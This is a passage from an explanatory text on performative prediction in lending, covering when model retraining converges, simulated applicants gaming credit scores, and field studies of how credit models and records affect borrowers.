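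In the example with two groups, raising θ by 0.1 changes repayment in each group by two percentage points, so the sensitivity ε is 0.2. Both γ and β are 2 (the features don't change, so only movement in the outcomes counts). The condition is therefore ε < 1, and the distance shrinks to a fifth each round, as in the sequence above.

The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, θ and φ:

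1. By the definition of ε, the two resulting distributions are at most ε × (the distance between θ and φ) apart.
2. By the definition of β, the slope of the average loss at any given point therefore differs between the two distributions by at most εβ × (that distance).
3. Retraining after φ gives the model at the bottom of φ's loss curve, where the slope is zero. On θ's loss curve, the slope at that same point can be at most εβ × (the distance between θ and φ).
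4. By the definition of γ, a point with such a small slope must be close to the bottom of θ's curve. Its distance from the bottom is at most εβ/γ × (the distance between θ and φ).

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges from any starting point to a single model, which further retraining leaves unchanged.

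### How retraining can fail

The theorem excludes sudden jumps in the population's response. In a counterexample from the same paper, the model gives everyone one estimate, θ, between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 for everyone if θ is at least ½, and 1 for everyone if θ is lower. Suppose θ is an estimate of default. A lender that sees a risk of 50% or more makes small loans, which everyone repays, and otherwise it makes large loans, on which everyone defaults. Retraining then produces

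1, 0, 1, 0, …

for ever. Each model perfectly fits the borrowers produced by the one before it and is completely wrong about its own. No stable model exists. The optimal one is θ = ½, which is wrong by half for every borrower.

In the 1950s, economists had already identified the role of jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon asked whether a published forecast could still come true when people react to it. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The line in the counterexample jumps over the diagonal at ½.

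A lender's cut-off is also a jump, since someone just below it gets no loan and someone just above it gets one. In a large population with varied scores, a small change to the cut-off affects few people, so the population as a whole may still respond smoothly. But Valdrighi and colleagues warn that thresholds can break the theorem's sensitivity condition, and they say researchers have not yet studied this case widely.

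Even when a stable model exists, retraining may move away from it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case where the average outcome is ε times the prediction. The stable prediction is 0, but each retraining multiplies the prediction by ε. If ε is 1.5, a prediction of 1 becomes 1.5, then 2.25, and grows without limit. Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss is not strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues give a loss that is linear in the model parameter θ, for which retraining switches θ between −1 and 1 however weak the feedback is.

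Hardt found that penalizing large predictions can make retraining settle even under strong positive feedback. One of Hardt's examples is a video site that displays a video more prominently when it predicts a longer watch time. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes based on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5. Ordinary retraining predicts 10 minutes, then 25, then 47.5, and so on. A penalty that halves each new prediction gives 5, then 8.75, then about 11.6, and eventually settles at 20. In Hardt's model, the settled predictions still rank videos by quality. But people watch for 40 minutes when the site predicts 20, so the fact that predictions have settled is not evidence that they are accurate.

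### A stable model can be the worst one

Retraining would be an adequate method if stable models were always close to optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most

2Lε/γ

where L limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The weaker the feedback, the closer the two must be. In the example with two groups, L is 2 if θ can range from 0 to 1, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance between 0.25 and 0.333 is only 0.083. A bound of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't tell the lender much.

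Miller and colleagues show that the bound can be useless. In their counterexample, the data are a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Suppose β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, which meets the conditions of the convergence theorem, and θ ranges from −10 to 10. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so a lender that starts at 10 moves to 8, then 6.4, and converges to the stable model at 0.

The performative risk is −0.3θ² (a negative loss is a gain). It is −30 at the start, −19.2 after one round and about −12.3 after two, and it rises towards 0, the worst value possible. Yet every round looks like an improvement to the lender at the time. In the first round, the old model's loss on the data that θ = 10 produced is −30, and the new model's is −32. The deterioration appears only after the new model has changed the data. With a wider range for θ, the gap between the stable model and the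 best one can be arbitrarily large.

In another example from Miller and colleagues, the average outcome always equals the prediction, so every model is stable. The models differ greatly in performative risk, because larger predictions also produce more variable outcomes, but retraining gives the lender no reason to switch from its first model. The researchers compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear their own opinions repeated and never find out whether these would hold up elsewhere.

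To find the optimal model, a lender has to learn how the population would respond to models it is not using. Miller and colleagues propose a method with two stages. The lender first deploys a series of randomly varied models to estimate how the data shift with θ, then uses that estimate to calculate which model would have the lowest performative risk. For a family of simple shifts, they prove that this method needs far fewer observations than adjusting the model by trial and error. They also show that, under an extra condition on the map, performative risk has no local minimum other than the global one if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. If ε is above γ/(2β), a search may stop at a model that is not optimal.

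The first stage sets real people's loan terms with randomly varied models, a drawback the mathematics does not account for. The second stage optimizes only prediction. In the example with two groups, the method would find θ = 0.333, which, of the three models, gives the weaker group the lowest chance of repaying.

### Simulated applicants who adapt to the score

Perdomo and colleagues built a credit simulation to see whether retraining settles with more realistic data. They took 18,357 records from a Kaggle data-science contest on predicting financial distress. About 45% of the people in the sample had defaulted. Each record has ten features, and the simulation let applicants change three of them: the share of their credit limit in use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. The other features, including age, stayed fixed.

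The applicants follow a rule from *strategic classification*, the study of people who change their features to get a better result from a known model. Each applicant wants a low estimate of default, but changing a feature by twice as much costs four times as much. The best compromise is

new feature = old feature − ε × (the model's weight on that feature)

The lender fits a logistic regression, and applicants respond by lowering the features that raise their estimated risk. A larger ε makes these changes easier. The changes don't affect whether an applicant defaults. The lender then retrains on the new features, and the cycle repeats.

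Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was too large. Of the values the researchers tried, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. They also tested a procedure that needs less computation because it adjusts the model by only one small step per round. It too settled for small values of ε, though none of the values they tried met the limit they had proved for it. Retraining is guaranteed to settle when ε is within these limits, but it can also settle when ε exceeds them.

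The researchers tested a wide range of values for ε, including 0.01 and 80. They scaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1. If the model's weight on a feature is 0.5, applicants shift that feature by 0.005 standard deviations when ε is 0.01. When ε is 80, they would shift it by 40 standard deviations, which no real applicant could do. We can't say whether a real lender's retraining would settle without knowing where real applicants fall in this range.

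Miller and colleagues used the same simulator to compare retraining with methods that aim for the optimal model. At ε = 0.0001, their two-stage method classified applicants considerably more accurately than two gradual forms of retraining and needed only a few thousand observations. At ε = 100, it lost a little accuracy, while the retraining methods stopped improving early. A trial-and-error search had not finished after a million observations at ε = 0.0001, and it never reached a useful accuracy at ε = 100. However, the two-stage method had an advantage because it assumed exactly the kind of shift that the simulator produces.

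The response rule also has every applicant shift each feature by the same amount. Everyone's estimated risk falls together and the deployed model still ranks them in the same order, so a lender could correct for the shift by moving its cut-off. Real applicants differ in what they can change. Only those with savings can pay down a credit card before applying, for example, which would change the ranking as well.

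### Margins of error that no longer hold

A lender may want each prediction to come with a range that contains the true outcome, for example, 90% of the time. *Conformal prediction* is a popular way to construct such ranges. The lender measures the model's errors on a hold-out sample, finds the margin that would have covered 90% of the outcomes, and puts that margin around each new prediction. The method works for any distribution, as long as the new cases come from the same distribution as the sample.

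Deployment can break that condition. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, used the same Kaggle data to simulate adapting applicants. When adaptation was strong, margins set from data collected before deployment were too narrow and covered well under 90% of outcomes. The researchers instead retrained the model until it was nearly stable, then set the margin using fresh data gathered under the final model. This kept coverage close to 90%, but the ranges were considerably wider.

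The theory measures feedback by a constant L (unrelated to the L above), which limits how much the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit. As L approaches 1, the data needed for a given precision grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². A lender needs about four times as much data at L = 0.5 as it would without feedback, and about a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, any method that guarantees 90% coverage in every such environment will sometimes give a range that includes every possible outcome.

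Mahrous and Di Pietro work out L for a lender with a cut-off. If getting a loan changes a person's chance of repayment by λ, and B is the greatest concentration of applicants at any score, then L is λB. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a loan changes the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points, and applicants near the cut-off are three times as concentrated as they would be if evenly spread. Then L is 0.3, and the lender needs about twice as much data. When L is too high, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend limiting how strongly the model affects decisions. The invented lender could do that by adding a quarter of a percentage point of interest, instead of half a point, for each point of estimated risk. This would change the deployed system but not the model.

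Sampling errors also carry over from one round to the next. Suppose that in the two-group example, an unlucky sample gives the lender θ = 0.22 instead of 0.20. Borrowers respond to 0.22, so the next retraining aims for 0.244 instead of 0.24 and adds its own sampling error. If each round adds the same amount of random error, the variance eventually reaches 1/(1 − ε²) times that of a single round. This is 4% more when ε is 0.2, but more than five times as much when ε is 0.9. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives general formulas for this inherited error. In the paper's simulations, conventional confidence regions, which account only for the latest sample, could miss the stable model far more often than their stated error rate, even after repeated retraining.

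### Changes that the model only partly causes

So far, the model has been the only thing that changes the population. Real borrowers also lose jobs, move house and live through recessions. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add such outside changes by mixing two distributions:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t

P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect, and it can change from one round, t, to the next. The number α_t is the share of the mixture that comes from P_t, from 0 to 1.

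A large outside share makes retraining less likely to diverge. If the share never falls below α, the condition for keeping up with the stable model weakens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). If the model affects only half the mixture, the feedback can be twice as strong. But the stable model may move from year to year. In the example with two groups, suppose half of all borrowers repay at 70% in one group and 30% in the other, whatever the lender does. The stable θ is then 0.222 instead of 0.25. If a change in the economy moves those rates to 60% and 40%, the stable θ drops to 0.167, although the other half of borrowers respond to the model just as before. A lender that retrains on last year's data therefore always moves toward last year's stable model.

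Lee and Zrnic tested this with credit records for 30,000 people and a simulated response much like the one in the Kaggle experiment. They added up how much worse each year's model did than that year's stable one. When the outside distribution changed at random every round, the total was lower if that distribution's share shrank quickly. When the outside distribution stayed the same, a large share gave the lower total because it kept the population steady. Predicting how well retraining will work therefore requires knowing how fast outside forces change as well as how strong they are.

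Hardt's two-step calculation also gives the wrong answer when outside conditions change. Suppose that between the two retrainings the effect of a borrower's record, μ, rises from 0.20 to 0.22 for reasons unrelated to the lender. The successive models have θ values of 0, 0.20 and 0.26. The ratio of the two steps is 0.3, so the lender would conclude that the feedback is 50% stronger than it is. It would calculate an optimal θ of 0.5, when the true value after the change is 0.367. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when conditions vary over time. The lender would need something to compare its borrowers with, such as similar people whom the model did not affect.

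### What the distribution map leaves out

The original map depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model in two different years must produce the same distribution, whatever happened in between. Lending doesn't work like that, because a default under last year's prices stays on the borrower's record this year. Such a map therefore cannot describe a lender that keeps the same model and rule while its applicants gradually become worse off.

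The map also gives only the population's final response, not how long it takes. Suppose the lender in the two-group example deploys the stable model, and repayment in the weaker group falls from 30% toward 25%, covering half the remaining distance each year. After one year it is 27.5%, and a lender that took this for the full response would estimate ε at 0.1 instead of 0.2. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes extensions in which each year's distribution depends on the previous year's as well as on the model. These are more realistic but make the lender's task harder, because the lender may have to keep a model in use for years to learn its long-run risk, and the economy will change in the meantime.

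The basic theory also assumes that the population responds to θ itself, as if applicants knew the model's parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this unrealistic in most situations, since institutions usually keep their models private. An applicant is more likely to see an offer, a refusal or perhaps a score. Some later versions of the theory let the population react only to a model's outputs, which fits the case where a high interest rate causes default. The basic theory further assumes that the lender sees outcomes for everyone in D(θ), but a lender sees repayment only for the loans it makes (the selective labels problem).

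The largest gap is in the evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a complete distribution map from real deployments. Such a map would record how the population responds to every model a lender might use. Trying many models on real people could be expensive or unethical, and the results would cover only the models tried. They would also apply to only one design of model, because another design's parameters would mean something different.

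Researchers therefore simulate the response. In the credit experiments above, the starting records are real, but a formula determines what applicants do next. Other researchers have chosen different formulas. In one that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, refused applicants copy some features from randomly chosen people instead of calculating the best change. Such simulations can test whether a theorem's conditions are too strict, or how well a method works when the feedback is stronger than expected, but they can't measure how strong the feedback is at an actual bank. The Kaggle simulation also leaves out the effect of price on default, because its applicants can change their features but not their outcomes.

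Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender might deal with the effect of price by making the interest rate an input to its default model. The lender could then compare a borrower's risk at 8% with the same borrower's at 24%, but it would still have to vary the rate at random to learn the difference.

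## Measuring what a deployment changed

If borrowers default more often after a lender adopts a new model or pricing rule, the change may be the cause, but so may a shortage of jobs, a different mix of borrowers, or chance. To separate these causes, researchers need to estimate how often borrowers would have defaulted without the change.

### Comparisons, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a lender raises its interest rate for one group from 8% to 12%, and the share who default goes from 9% to 14%. In a *before-and-after comparison*, the entire five-point increase in defaults is treated as an effect of the higher rate. This is the weakest design, because the increase also includes the effect of everything else that changed in the meantime.

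A *natural experiment* uses an event that researchers did not arrange, such as a new law, that affected some people but not others like them. Suppose a neighbouring lender kept its rate at 8%, and defaults among similar borrowers there rose from 9% to 12%. Three of the five points then probably have another cause, such as a factory closing, which leaves two as the estimated effect of the rate change. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that default rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither lender had changed its rate. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but not whether they would have done so in the year of the rate change.

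The remaining two points may still not mean that the higher rate made anyone more likely to default. Safe borrowers can often find a cheaper loan elsewhere, so a rate of 12% may leave the lender with riskier customers. A *randomized deployment*, the strongest design, can rule this out. The lender advertises 12% to everyone, waits until people accept, and then lowers the rate to 8% for a randomly chosen half. Both halves had accepted 12%, so any difference in defaults between them comes from the rate or from chance.

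A difference in default rates can be due to chance. If 14% of 1,000 borrowers default at one interest rate and 12% of 1,000 default at another, the margin of error on the two-point difference is about three points, so the true effect could be zero. With 10,000 borrowers at each rate, the margin is about one point. A lottery at one lender also can't show how the market would respond if every lender changed its prices at once, though a new law sometimes can.

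### Mortgage lenders who stopped checking

Models that predict loan defaults failed on a large scale in the US market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied loans issued between 1997 and 2006. Lenders *securitize* loans by selling them to investors, who then bear the losses from default. The share of subprime loans that lenders securitized rose over those years from about 30% to almost 85%, according to the paper's 2009 draft, which is also the source of the figures below.

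The explanation depends on two kinds of information. *Hard information* is what an investor can verify, such as a credit score. *Soft information* is what a loan officer can find out but can't prove to an investor, for example that the applicant's job looks insecure or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Soft information takes time to collect. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to collect it, but one that sells them has little reason to, because investors pay the same for any two loans with the same hard information and interest rate.

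Suppose 100 applicants have identical hard information, and 20 of them would default. A loan officer interviews everyone, spots ten of the 20 and refuses them. Of the 90 who get loans, ten default, so a model fitted to these records estimates a risk of 11%. The lender then begins selling its loans and stops the interviews. All 100 applicants get loans and 20% default. The model still predicts 11%, little more than half the actual rate, although no applicant's chance of repaying has changed.

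Interest rates moved as this account predicts. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan's size relative to the home's value) accounted for about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and about 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600, where soft information matters most, and by about 2.5% a year for higher scores.

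Rajan and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans. They used it to predict defaults on later loans within two years of issue. The table shows the results. The last two columns come from separate models, which they refitted each year on all the earlier loans. "Low documentation" means the borrower did not verify their income.

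| Year of loan | Defaults predicted by the 1997–2000 model | Actual defaults | Shortfall in refitted model, low documentation | Shortfall in refitted model, full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 5.2 points | 3.5 points |
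| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 10.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 20.1 points | 9.8 points |

The model predicted too few defaults every year, and the gap kept growing. Between 2001 and 2003 actual defaults fell, but the predictions fell faster. Borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 637 over those years, so their credit records improved more than their repayment did.

The errors were also largest where a loan officer's judgement would have been most useful. They were larger for borrowers who had low scores or put little of their own money into the home. Among loans from 2006, errors were about a third smaller for borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher. From 2003 onwards, errors were larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones, even though lenders made both kinds in largely the same neighbourhoods.

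As a control, the researchers fitted a model to low-documentation loans from the first years of the period and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization became common. Its predictions were off by less than one percentage point in both years.

Falling house prices are another possible explanation for the errors, but they can't account for those on the 2001 to 2004 loans, because national prices did not fall in the two years after those loans were made. For later loans, the researchers gave the refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no real lender could have known. This reduced the average error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, so falling prices explain roughly 40% of the 2005 error and 60% of the 2006 error.

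The spread of interest rates at each score narrowed, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that cheaper funding led lenders to accept riskier people. Lenders would have charged those people more, and the spread would have widened.

The study is still mainly a before-and-after comparison of a whole market. Its database had no figures on how much each lender securitized, and it contained only loans lenders had sold, even in the early years. The researchers therefore couldn't compare sold loans with loans lenders kept. They cite other work that made a similar comparison and found more defaults in a group of loans that lenders were more likely to sell than in a group with similar recorded risk that they were less likely to sell.

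### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues present their result as an example of the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument about models that predict the effects of government policy. Statistical relationships often result from decisions people make under existing rules. When the rules change, people decide differently and the old relationship may no longer hold, so a forecast that relies on it can be wrong however well it fitted past data.

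In the mortgage market, the relationship between credit score and default depended partly on loan officers who turned away risky applicants with acceptable scores. The model's parameters reflected this screening, although no variable recorded it. When lenders stopped screening this way, borrowers with the same score defaulted more often.

Collecting a longer history may not help, and Rajan and colleagues argue that it can make matters worse because it mixes data from periods in which lenders behaved differently. Regulators have a similar problem if they use models that predict default to decide how much capital a bank must hold, because this gives banks a reason to make loans whose risk the model underestimates.

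This feedback loop can occur without any change in borrowers. The investors' reliance on reported variables changed which applicants got loans. However, the study can't isolate the effect of using a statistical model, because investors who priced loans by a rule of thumb based on the same variables would have given lenders the same reason to stop checking.

### Models that failed without securitization

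Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, found that default models did not become more reliable once securitization stopped, though they should have if securitization had caused the failure. Their working paper, published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), uses data on millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016. Private securitization, the kind that Rajan and colleagues studied, took in about 42% of new first mortgages in 2006 but collapsed around 2008 and never recovered.

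Kiefer and Mayock fitted a separate model to each year's loans and used each one to predict the number of defaults in every other year. For home-purchase loans, the 2006 model predicted 37% too few defaults for 2007. The 2007 model predicted 363% too many for 2015, and the 2015 model predicted 84% too few for 2007. Predictions were much more accurate when the two years had similar economic conditions. The 2012 model's predictions for 2013 to 2016 ranged from 5% too many defaults to 20% too few.

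They also gave the models the actual later figures for unemployment, mortgage rates and house prices. This cut the 2006 model's error for 2007 from 37% to 12%. But a model fitted to 2009 loans still predicted 42% too many defaults for 2015, even though both years came after the collapse of private securitization. A *random forest*, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, usually did worse than logistic regression, so the models probably didn't fail because their formula was too simple.

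Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to what the models leave out. Borrowers tend to default after some event, such as losing a job while owing more than the home is worth. A lender can't observe that event in advance, so it uses substitutes such as the loan-to-value ratio. This ratio matters a great deal when house prices fall but hardly at all when they rise, because then even someone who borrowed the full price soon owes less than the home is worth. Borrowing at least 99% of the home's value instead of less than 60% raised the chance of default by about 18 percentage points in the 2007 data and about one point in the 2016 data.

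A model's failure in a new period therefore doesn't prove that lenders changed how they choose borrowers, because a change in the economy can also cause it. But the FDIC paper doesn't show that securitization was harmless. Its data begin in 2004, after much of the rise in securitization, and it doesn't explain why the earlier errors were concentrated among low-documentation borrowers.

That difference between loan types is the strongest remaining evidence for Rajan and colleagues' case, but it is not conclusive. People who can't document their income may suffer more in a downturn. The share of low-documentation loans also rose from about 24% in 2000 to 44% in 2006, so the kind of borrower taking them may have changed for reasons other than weaker checks.

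The two papers also differ on whether a longer history helps. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting logistic regression to data from a mixture of economic conditions generally made it more stable, though this did little for the random forest. A model can learn about another recession from data on past ones, but it can't learn about a new lending practice that never appeared in the data.

### Deleting defaults from credit records

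A law that changes credit records comes closer to isolating the effect of an estimate, because it changes lenders' estimates but not the borrowers. In February 2012, Chile ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone whose defaults totalled no more than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). The order covered 21% of adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues measured the results in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2019), using records on 5.6 million bank borrowers.

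The researchers trained random forests to predict each person's risk of default with and without the deleted records. Without the records, a model can't distinguish people who had defaulted from otherwise similar people who had not, so it gives both groups an estimate between the two they would get with the records. The deletion therefore lowered some people's estimated risk, raised other people's and left a third group's almost unchanged. The researchers used the third group as the comparison in a difference-in-differences calculation. They also sorted borrowers in the same way at earlier dates, when there was no deletion, and found that the groups' borrowing had moved in parallel.

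| Change in estimated risk | Size of the change | Effect on borrowing over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | down 29% | up 11.8% |
| Higher | up 22% | down 6.4% |
| Both groups together | | down 3.5% |

Total borrowing fell because more people's estimates rose than fell. The median interest rate on small loans also rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26%. That figure is only a before-and-after comparison, but a general rise in interest rates is an unlikely cause because the rate on large loans did not change.

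The main worry about the design is that the deletion might also have affected the comparison group. Liberman and colleagues checked this by comparing defaulters in that group on either side of the 2.5-million-peso limit. Those just below it, whose records were deleted, borrowed no differently from those just above it, whose records remained. The size of the changes in estimated risk is less certain, because the random forests stand in for whatever models the banks used.

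The study is good evidence that changing an estimate changes who gets credit. It does not show a self-fulfilling loop, because its main outcome is borrowing, not repayment. A simple comparison of people with and without defaults would also overstate the gain to those with defaults. Their borrowing rose by 46% relative to the other group, but part of that difference arose because people whose records had been clean all along borrowed less.

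The United States removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports in 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that, a year later, people who had a record removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. As in Chile, the change also affected people who had no such records. Among them, credit shifted from people in parts of the market where public records were common to people in parts where they were rare.

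### When a bad record costs someone a job

A prediction of default can fulfil itself only if a worse credit record makes someone less able to repay, as losing work would. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) studied a natural experiment in Sweden that affected how long bad-credit flags lasted. One additional year of negative information reduced employment by three percentage points and wages by $1,000. The fall in credit was only a quarter as large, which suggests that a bad record can do more damage through employers than through lenders. Some people turned to self-employment, and the evidence suggested that the most creditworthy of the past defaulters bore much of the harm.

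In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) found no such effect on jobs in the US when a bankruptcy flag disappeared from people's credit reports. Credit scores, card balances and mortgage borrowing rose sharply. But tax records showed no change in employment or earnings, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that US employers judge applicants on many things besides credit reports.

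The two studies cover different countries and different kinds of bad record, so both can be right. Together they suggest that whether a bad record leads to lost work depends on how employers use it, which the lender doesn't control. Both results concern credit and work, so even the Swedish one doesn't show how many people later defaulted because of the flag.

### Approving loans and setting rates by lottery

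In *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman directly tested the effect of refusing people loans. A South African lender, whose loans cost about 200% a year, agreed to reconsider randomly chosen applicants whom it had narrowly rejected. In a later survey, those chosen for reconsideration were better off on average than the others across a wide range of outcomes, including keeping a job. Karlan and Zinman also found some evidence that the lender made a profit on these loans.

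Because a lottery chose between otherwise similar applicants, this is strong evidence that refusal harmed people at the margin. The experiment compared an expensive loan with no loan from that lender, so it is not evidence about a self-fulfilling price, and the borrowers might have done even better with a cheaper loan. It also provides little evidence about people whom the lender considered much riskier.

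Karlan and Zinman's *Observing Unobservables* (2009) comes closer to testing the price itself. A South African lender mailed loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates to about 58,000 former clients. Some who accepted then learned that their rate would be lower than the one in the letter. The lender also promised some borrowers cheaper future loans if they repaid on time. The promise clearly reduced defaults, but there was weaker evidence that a lower rate on the current loan did.

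That is a reason not to assume that high prices cause many defaults. The experiment does not rule the effect out, because it covered people who had already borrowed from this lender and repaid well enough to get another offer. A larger or longer loan might strain a household's budget more.

### People who learn the scoring rule

Borrowers can also change the facts a model uses, as the simulated applicants did when they adjusted their credit records. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsung Knight tested this with real people in Kenya, where some lenders score applicants on how they use their phones. Their smartphone app, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), imitated such a lender by recording how participants used their phones and paying them according to a scoring rule.

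The researchers first measured how hard it was for people to change different habits by paying them to do so. They then compared an ordinary machine-learning rule with one that used these measurements to rely less on habits that are easy to fake. When participants knew how the rules worked, the second kind made better decisions.

The experiment is direct evidence that people respond to a scoring rule, and that a designer can partly predict how. The researchers estimated the cost of responding from people's behaviour, which the Kaggle simulation did not do. But participants earned payments instead of loans, so nobody could repay or default, and people might respond more or less strongly when a real loan is at stake.

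### Performative power

These studies each measure a different outcome, which makes it hard to compare how strongly different companies affect people. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a common measure in *Performative Power* (2022). A company's *performative power* is the most it could change people's data, on average, by choosing a different action:

Performative power = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

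Here F is the set of actions the company could take, u is one person, z(u) is that person's data under the company's current conduct, and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the company took action f. Whoever applies the measure has to choose the actions, the period and the distance metric.

In the earlier example, 100 borrowers all pay 24% interest and 36 default. At 8%, only 20 would have defaulted. Suppose 8% is the only alternative the lender could offer, and the distance is 1 if a borrower's outcome changes and 0 if it doesn't. Sixteen of the 100 outcomes would change, so the lender's performative power over these borrowers is 0.16. It would be zero if the interest rate didn't affect anyone's outcome.

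A randomized trial would find the same 16-point gap between the two default rates, without identifying the 16 borrowers. In general, the gap gives only the minimum share of outcomes that changed. If a lower price prevented 20 defaults and caused four others, 24 outcomes would change, but the default rate would still fall by 16 points. Trying a single action also gives only a minimum, because another action might have had a larger effect.

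Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt measured performative power in web search in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results, for example by swapping two of them, before the page appeared. This imitated a change in the search engine's ranking, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. From tens of thousands of clicks, they found that moving a result could substantially change how often people clicked it, although it still linked to the same page.

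That cleanly measures one step, the effect of a ranking on people's choices, but it covers only their immediate response. Over several months, the search engine might learn from the altered clicks, and website owners might change their pages to regain a higher position.

### What researchers have observed in lending

The table separates the parts of the feedback loop for which there is field evidence from those that researchers have only simulated.

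| Step | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A changed estimate alters who gets credit | natural experiments in Chile and the US | the banks' actual models |
| Refusal affects an applicant's life | randomized approvals in South Africa | applicants far below the cut-off |
| A bad record reduces employment | found in Sweden but not in the US | whether it leads to later defaults |
| Lenders' conduct changes the meaning of a score | subprime mortgages, with the economy as a partial rival cause | the separate effect of using a model |
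| A higher price causes default | randomized rates in South Africa, with weak results | larger and longer loans |
| Applicants adapt to a known rule | field experiment in Kenya | real loans and repayment |
| Repeated retraining settles, diverges or reaches a bad stable model | simulations and proofs | field measurements over several rounds |

None of these field studies follows one lender's model through the whole loop, in which the model's estimates affect prices, the prices affect defaults, and those defaults affect the next version of the model. Several of these steps do occur, but multiplying their effects together wouldn't give the strength of the whole loop, because the studies cover different people, countries and kinds of loan.

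## Judging the effect on borrowers as well as the accuracy

A model can be accurate and stable on the population it produces and still miss its alignment target, because neither property depends on whether borrowers end up better or worse off. If the target is, for example, that people with Dev's record are no worse off after two years, someone has to measure those borrowers' finances or a proxy for them to check it.

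### Two ways for accuracy to rise

A lender's predictions may improve after deployment because the model has learned more about borrowers, or because the lender's decisions have made borrowers easier to predict, as happened to the weaker group in the two-group example. *Systemic Fairness* (2023) reports a simulation of the second effect. Over several rounds of applications, the simulated lenders approved a growing share of the people who would repay. Applicants' scores rose when they repaid and fell when they defaulted, so the gap between strong and weak applicants widened and the models could distinguish them more easily.

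A lender that judges itself by accuracy can score better because its borrowers defaulted, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 45% chance of repaying, and a default would lower a person's chance to 15%. If the lender refuses them all, it wrongly refuses 45 people, and does so again when they reapply. If it lends to them all instead, 45 repay and 55 default. When they reapply, the lender approves the 45, of whom about 25 will default, and refuses the 55, of whom about eight would have repaid. It makes 33 mistakes in this second round instead of 45, although the group's average chance of repaying has fallen from 45% to 28.5%.

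Valdrighi and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation that started from US credit-score data. They assumed that a default lowered a score by 150 points and that nothing could raise a score. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, its accuracy improved while their average chance of repaying fell. When the researchers measured the lender's profits and losses instead of its accuracy, accepting more of these applicants never helped the lender.

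Falling accuracy can be a good sign if a prediction is self-negating. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of US school districts that offer extra help to students whom a model expects not to graduate.

### Expected changes in a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, judge a lending rule by what happens to borrowers' scores afterwards. The expected change for someone who gets a loan is

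Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

where x is the person's score, ρ(x) is the chance that they repay, c₊ is the gain after repayment and c₋ is the (negative) change after default. The average change for a whole group is

Δμ = the sum, over all scores x, of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender approves. People who are refused keep their old score. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. Liu and colleagues call a decline *active harm*.

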